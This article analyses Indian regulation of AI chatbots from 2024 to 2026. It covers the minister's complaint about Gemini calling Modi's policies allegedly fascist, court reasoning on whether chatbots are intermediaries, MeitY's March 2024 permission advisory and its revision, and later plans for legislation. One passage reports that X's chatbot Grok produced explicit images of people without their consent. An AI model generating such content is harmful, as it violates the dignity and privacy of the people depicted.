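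The rule does not mention bias, as Prateek Waghre, then head of the digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, pointed out in Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*. Little seems to have come of the complaint at the time, but three months later a senior official cited it as evidence that Google had done this before, according to IndianYug (2024), relaying The Indian Express.

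### "Is Modi a fascist?"

In February 2024 the journalist Arnab Ray posted screenshots of Gemini answering that question about three leaders. Gemini wrote that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". It attributed the accusations to factors including the BJP's Hindu nationalism, "its crackdown on dissent" and "its use of violence against religious minorities".

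The other two answers were more guarded. Scroll's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024) quotes Gemini as calling the question about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, "complex and highly contested". Asked about Donald Trump, Gemini replied that elections were a complex topic with fast-changing information and suggested a Google search.

Another journalist called Gemini "downright malicious" and asked the government to take note. Chandrasekhar responded less than twelve hours later, on 23 February. "These are direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)", he wrote, and of "several provisions of the Criminal code", without naming the provisions. He tagged Google and his own ministry.

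Google said the next day that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini "may not always be reliable", especially on current events and political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law" and that India's digital citizens "are NOT to be experimented on", according to Rediff's *Digital Nagriks Not To Be Experimented On, Warns MoS IT To Google* (2024). He was again applying his user-harm test, but now to the release of unreliable models in general rather than to a particular bad answer. A week later, MeitY included this broader concern in an advisory on AI models.

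It is less certain that the ministry sent Google a formal notice. On 23 February MeitY was "set to issue" one, according to Banerjee's *AI tool’s reply on PM Narendra Modi has Google in trouble*, and the next day The Tribune wrote that the ministry had demanded an explanation. In early March Chandrasekhar said that a notice had gone out and that Google had apologised. *Google Apologizes to Indian Govt for Gemini's Unreliable Results on PM Modi* (Lokmat Times, 2024) repeated his account. Google's public statement contained no apology. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that "we got it wrong". But Google was also being criticised for the inaccurate historical images Gemini had been producing, so the memo does not confirm an apology over Modi.

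### Whose words are a chatbot's?

To accuse Google of breaking Rule 3(1)(b), Chandrasekhar had to assume that the company was acting as an intermediary when Gemini answered. That would mean the answer came from someone else.

In *Generative AI*, the lawyer Anusha Mohapatra argues that a model produces nothing until someone prompts it, which would make the user the "originator" and the company merely the provider of a tool. This is plausible if the user dictates the content, for instance by telling a chatbot to write that a certain doctor sells fake medicines. It is much less plausible here, because whoever typed "Is Modi a fascist?" chose the subject but had no say in the reply.

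The people who wrote Gemini's training data are another possibility. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer at the firm Trilegal, rejected this in Scroll. He said that millions of people have opinions about Modi, and that a chatbot that learns from them to compose a response isn't passing on third-party information, whereas a search engine does so when it displays a newspaper's sentence, and the reader can see the source.

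That leaves the company, and the only Indian court to have examined the question closely leans toward that answer. IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT left its links out of answers. It argued, much as Chandrasekhar had about Google, that ChatGPT was an intermediary and had broken one of the IT Rules. On 20 May 2026, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur of the Calcutta High Court refused an interim order. The judge reasoned that a search engine works like a directory, while ChatGPT generates new content and is "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary", according to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026). ChatGPT therefore looked like an originator, a category that by definition excludes intermediaries, so the rule IndiaMart relied on did not apply.

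On that reasoning, Rule 3(1)(b) didn't apply to Gemini's answer either. But the ruling is provisional. SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?* explains that Kapur called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial, with expert evidence. Kapur also asked for liability to be divided between developers and users through legislation, "not only through Government Advisories".

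MeitY has continued to apply the due-diligence rules to AI output. In January 2026 it sent X a notice after the company's chatbot Grok produced a flood of explicit images of people without their consent, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* (2026). The ministry had a better argument against X than against Google, because the Grok images were circulating on X, which hosts its users' posts, while Gemini gave its answer in a private chat. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology-policy site Medianama, told Scroll that Gemini "did not make the information public" and that the person who shared the screenshot did. Chandrasekhar complained about the answer on X, and if Pahwa is right, X was the only intermediary hosting a publication about Modi.

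Google is still subject to the law. Without safe harbour, it can be sued directly by anyone its chatbot defames. The Penal Code also applies whether or not Google is an intermediary, so Chandrasekhar's accusation under the Code, which he left unexplained, is more promising than the other half of his case.

### Would "has been accused" break the rule?

Even if Rule 3(1)(b) did cover Gemini, its ban on misinformation applies only to someone who "knowingly and intentionally" communicates it, or communicates information that is "patently false and untrue or misleading". The Wire objected that Gemini had made a statement of fact, since some experts have characterised Modi's policies as fascist. Chandrasekhar did not explain what was false about Gemini's statement.

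The objection holds for Gemini's first sentence but less well for the second. The phrase "its use of violence against religious minorities" attributes the violence to the party without saying "alleged" or naming an accuser. A BJP lawyer would start with that phrase. Readers can also take an attributed accusation as an endorsement. Even The Wire, which was defending the answer, opened its article by reporting that Gemini had said yes.

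It is hard to show that a contested political judgment is "patently false", and intent would be even harder to prove. Pranesh Prakash, a technology-policy expert, pointed out that a language model can give opposite answers to the same prompt. A single screenshot is therefore poor evidence of Google's intent.

### Unequal treatment and political criticism

The randomness also weakens the charge of bias, because a fair comparison would need many answers about each leader. Organiser's *Battle against AI bias* (2024), a piece in a Hindu nationalist weekly that backed the minister, in effect conceded this by calling for a systematic test of chatbots on Indian political subjects, from caste to the farmers' protests. But the reply about Trump reads like a stock refusal that Google had prepared for questions about American elections. If so, Google had protected an American candidate from a question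 that it let Gemini answer about an Indian one, two months before India voted. That is a reasonable complaint, and a false answer repeated to many voters could do real damage, but the IT Rules don't require companies to treat politicians equally.

Critics objected that Chandrasekhar was threatening a company with criminal law for summarising criticism of his own party's leader. The lawyer Apar Gupta asked whether a minister or a body independent of the ministry should hold such powers. Nover (2024), in *A warning from India*, called Gemini's answer "a mere synopsis of expert opinion" and warned that AI companies might censor their products to please governments. Chandrasekhar had made much the same argument about internet users in his 2013 petition.

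A few weeks later Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer in India, "out of an abundance of caution". The Reuters Institute thought the dispute might have helped prompt the restriction, though Google did not give it as the reason. The restriction removed the unequal treatment, but it also made Gemini less useful to Indian voters who wanted to ask about any candidate.

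## What did the March 2024 advisory demand, and why was it revised within two weeks?

On 1 March 2024 MeitY told internet companies to get the government's permission before they offered untested or unreliable AI models in India. Start-up founders protested, and lawyers could find nothing in the IT Act that let the ministry require this. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement without the permission clause.

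### The text of 1 March

Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated the cyber law group at MeitY, signed the ministry's two-page letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Chandrasekhar's name does not appear in it. Chatterjee addressed "all intermediaries / platforms", complained that they were neglecting their due diligence under the IT Rules, and added to the demands in the December 2023 advisory on deepfakes.

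The first demand was that companies "ensure" nobody could use AI on their services to share anything on the Rule 3(1)(b) list or otherwise break the IT Act. The rule itself requires only reasonable efforts. IPRMENTLAW, an Indian media-law site, later asked whether a company would be in breach if a user typed something unlawful into its chatbot, since no company can fully control what people type.

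Companies also had to ensure that their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a comparison by the law firm AZB & Partners, points out that neither this advisory nor its replacement explained what counted as bias. The bias clause casts doubt on Chandrasekhar's statement to Google in November that biased AI models violated Rule 3(1)(b), because the ministry would hardly have needed the clause if they did. Some bias is also very hard to remove. Many Indian languages give nouns a gender, as the lawyer Tripathy noted in *Analysis* (2024), so a model may give a gendered answer where the user wanted a neutral one.

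The third demand caused most of the trouble. It required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to users "on Indian Internet". "Under-testing" could mean either still in testing or not tested enough. "Unreliable" was worse because it could apply to every language model, since they all make mistakes. Google had said six days earlier that Gemini "may not always be reliable", which in effect described it as a product that needed permission.

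The ministry did not explain how to apply. Tripathy wrote that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model was reliable, and that nobody knew what information an applicant should send.

A company with permission still had to warn users that the output might be wrong. The ministry suggested a "consent popup", which JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) described as odd because such a pop-up is meant to obtain consent, not just to give a warning. Companies also had to tell users in their terms of service what would happen to people who shared unlawful material, which the IT Rules already required.

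The clause on synthetic content covered any service that let people create or alter text, sound or video that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake. The ministry advised these services to attach a label or permanent metadata (information stored inside a file) to such content. This would have to show that the material came from that service, or identify the user, the service and the "creator or first originator". Doing so is feasible for video but much less so for text, because the metadata is lost when someone copies a chatbot's paragraph into a message.

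Finally, the ministry wanted companies to comply immediately and submit an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days, by 16 March. It reminded them that breaking the Act or the rules could lead to prosecution.

### Chandrasekhar's clarifications

Chandrasekhar posted two clarifications on X on 4 March, which Sinha (2024) compared with the advisory's text in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. In the first, he said the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. In the second, he reminded companies that they could already face criminal charges and lose their safe harbour over unlawful content. He presented asking for permission as a form of insurance for companies that put "lab level /undertested AI platforms onto public Internet". He blamed the "noise and confusion" on people who should know better, and added a shrugging emoji.

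The first post contradicts the letter. The letter required a Hyderabad start-up about to release a Telugu chatbot to get permission, but the minister said it didn't need to. Tripathy wrote that the posts had no statutory effect but showed what the ministry intended. They therefore could not cancel a legal duty, though the letter had probably not created one either. The start-up mainly needed to know whether the ministry would act against it, and the minister's post was some guide to that. The post would have carried less weight in court, where a judge deciding whether the start-up had kept its safe harbour would look at the Act and the rules.

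Vaishnaw, the senior minister, gave a similar account on the same day but, according to AZB & Partners, confined the advisory to "significant social media intermediaries". The IT Rules define these as services with at least 5 million registered users in India that mainly let users interact with one another. A chatbot does not do that, so on a strict reading his statement exempted Gemini.

Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists the eight recipients of both March letters: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Twitter, Snap, ShareChat, Google/YouTube "for Gemini" and Microsoft/LinkedIn "for OpenAI". The ministry seems to have reached chatbot makers through social networks that they or their partners owned. The list supports Chandrasekhar's claim that the ministry meant the advisory for large companies. DataGuidance's *India* (2024) reported that the advisory was still not on the ministry's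 website on 12 March, so other companies had little information about it.

The insurance argument is weaker than the claim about scope. Sinha asked which law allowed the government to give extra protection to a company supposedly breaking the law, and why start-ups should go without it. Neither post contains an answer. If an approved chatbot falsely accused a doctor of selling fake medicines, the doctor could still sue its maker, because nothing in section 79 makes the government's permission a defence.

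In the second post, Chandrasekhar seemed to treat the advisory as a reminder of existing penalties, and Vaishnaw said outright that it was not binding. But their ministry was considering firmer law at the time. In January 2024 it had indicated that it might add duties on AI models to Rule 3(1)(b) if the Digital India Act took longer than expected. AZB & Partners inferred from media reports that the advisory came out of the work on that Act, which would mean the ministry was trying out requirements it had not yet managed to put in a bill.

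### The objections

Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Another critic complained that it "kills startups trying to build something in the field", since only giant companies could afford testing and approval. Others warned of a new "license-raj", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. The phrase refers to the permits Indian businesses needed for most major decisions until the reforms of 1991.

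The government replied with Chandrasekhar's exemption for start-ups, which would have answered the objection if the advisory itself had included it and defined "start-up". AZB & Partners pointed out that some start-ups have very large user bases. Perplexity was a start-up that competed with Google, and Srinivas could not have told from the post whether it was exempt. A small company would also have wanted to know how large it could grow before it needed permission.

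The lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to require permission. Tripathy called the clause arguably an overreach, because it created a licensing system for AI that the IT Act does not provide for. Sinha noted that the letter cited no law allowing the government to demand prior approval. The US government had taken a lighter approach in October 2023, when it ordered AI developers to disclose the results of their safety tests but did not make them wait for a licence.

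The government replied that the advisory was not binding, and officials described it as guidance. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* also says that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. But this defence concedes the lawyers' point, because a demand for "explicit permission" is only a request if nobody has to comply. Relying on the defence was also somewhat risky, because much of the advisory restated binding duties in Rule 3. Tripathy therefore advised all intermediaries, not just the big ones, to take the replacement advisory seriously.

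The third group of critics feared political control. India was weeks from a general election, and Chandrasekhar had just accused Google of breaking the law over Gemini's answer about Modi. The Internet Governance Project argued that a permission rule aimed at large platforms would let the government control which AI systems Indians could use. It compared Gemini with Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched the month before, which had also given false and invented answers but attracted much less attention.

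The Krutrim comparison is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Google has far more users in India, which is a good reason to watch it more closely, and one of the eight recipients, ShareChat, is Indian. The ministry could also point to a real danger of AI-made falsehoods during the campaign. OpenAI had met the Election Commission in February to discuss how to prevent misuse of ChatGPT. The stronger argument against the rule is that it let ministers who were about to fight an election decide whether a chatbot was "unreliable", with no definition to limit them and no procedure for appeal. Even an honest minister who refused permission to a chatbot that criticised the government would have found it hard to avoid looking partisan.

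### The replacement of 15 March

The new advisory, like the old one, took effect immediately. *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*, a summary by another law firm, Saraf and Partners, describes most of the changes.

| | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | All intermediaries and platforms | Unchanged |
| Under-tested or unreliable AI | Government permission and a label | Label only |
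| Warning to users | Consent pop-up suggested | Pop-up or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Also any other law in force |
| Bias and elections | Systems must not permit bias or threaten elections | Unchanged |
| Synthetic content | Label or metadata that can identify its source | Kept, and must also identify whoever alters it |
| Status report | Within 15 days | Dropped |

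The reference to other laws added little in practice, because the last item in Rule 3(1)(b) already covers anything that breaks another law. The law firms nevertheless saw it as significantly widening the scope, and AZB & Partners called the result "expansive to say the least".

Accounts of the metadata clause conflict. MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024) reports that the ministry removed the words "first originator", while JSA reads the new clause as covering both the originator and anyone who later changes the material. The difference matters for privacy because a service can record edits made with its own tools fairly easily, but may have to follow a file across other companies' services to find out who first made it.

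The new text left out the ministers' clarifications. It still addressed all intermediaries and platforms, and still did not define "unreliable". The Hyderabad start-up therefore no longer needed permission under any reading, but the advisory, taken literally, required it to label its chatbot, prevent all bias and tag its output. Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* claims that the eight large recipients still needed permission. That is probably a mistake, as the other law firms and Business Today all report that the ministry dropped the requirement.

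Saraf and Partners attributed the ministry's quick reversal to the backlash, and AZB & Partners wrote that industry concerns were "presumably" the reason. The timing fits that explanation, but the ministry may also have had practical reasons. By 4 March the two ministers had said that the permission clause was not binding and did not apply to most companies, and the ministry had no procedure for handling applications, so it gave up little by deleting the clause. The replacement also came out one day before the status reports were due, so the ministry did not have to decide what to do about companies that had not sent one. There is no public sign that any company filed a report or asked for permission.

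Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, published by a South Asia institute in Singapore, saw the withdrawal more favorably, as evidence of the government's "nimbleness and agility". Two weeks is fast for a ministry to correct a mistake, but a draft released for comment would have drawn the same objections without telling companies to comply "with immediate effect". MeitY regularly publishes such drafts for changes to the IT Rules.

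### From "not needed" to "the time is getting right"

After Chandrasekhar left office, the government moved away from requiring permission and, for a while, from legislating. Vaishnaw described its approach as "techno-legal", meaning that technical tools such as deepfake detectors would address some of the problems that other countries handle through law. "Technology should be allowed to evolve first. Regulatory structures can follow," he said, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. Chandrasekhar had said at Bletchley Park that letting technology evolve before regulating it was the mistake governments made with social media.

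MeitY published its AI Governance Guidelines, which the government described as risk-based, on 5 November 2025. They contain seven principles and recommendations in six areas. On 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), the government told the upper house that it could rely on existing laws and industry regulators, and that India did not need a single law across all sectors at that stage. The government acknowledged that AI could cause bias, discrimination and exclusion, but thought the IT Act and the data protection law could deal with many of the risks.

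The position taken "at that stage" lasted about half a year. In February 2026 the ministry amended the IT Rules to make labels on synthetic audio and video compulsory, so one demand from the March 2024 letters became law. By June Vaishnaw was saying India might need a new legal framework. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but that "we may need to make a new law". He added that he and Vaishnaw had always promised to look at regulation when the time was right, and that "it appears that the time is getting right". Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that Krishnan gave no timetable.

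On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. It would cover safety, security, retraining for workers and limits on harm, and would form the basis for regulations. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists "user harm" among the subjects, the term Chandrasekhar had used as his test three years before. But Vaishnaw also said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). That could mean anything from technical standards written by companies to self-regulation.

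In the same speech, he announced that the government will draw up a list of approved companies, and only those on it may bid for AI projects in central and state departments. This form of prior approval resembles the permission clause of March 2024 but has a much stronger legal basis, because a government can choose its own suppliers without licensing what everyone else uses.

On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported. EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had changed since December. Vaishnaw also urged the countries with the three or four strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, a smaller group than Chandrasekhar had wanted at Bletchley.

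The 30 days ran out on 7 November. Vaishnaw had already loosened the deadline to "the coming weeks", and on 6 December the paper was a month late. Hindustan Times reported that the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption. This is a fair reason for a short delay, since a paper written in October might already need changes. But new models now come out every few weeks, so the same reason will still apply whenever the ministry is ready to publish.
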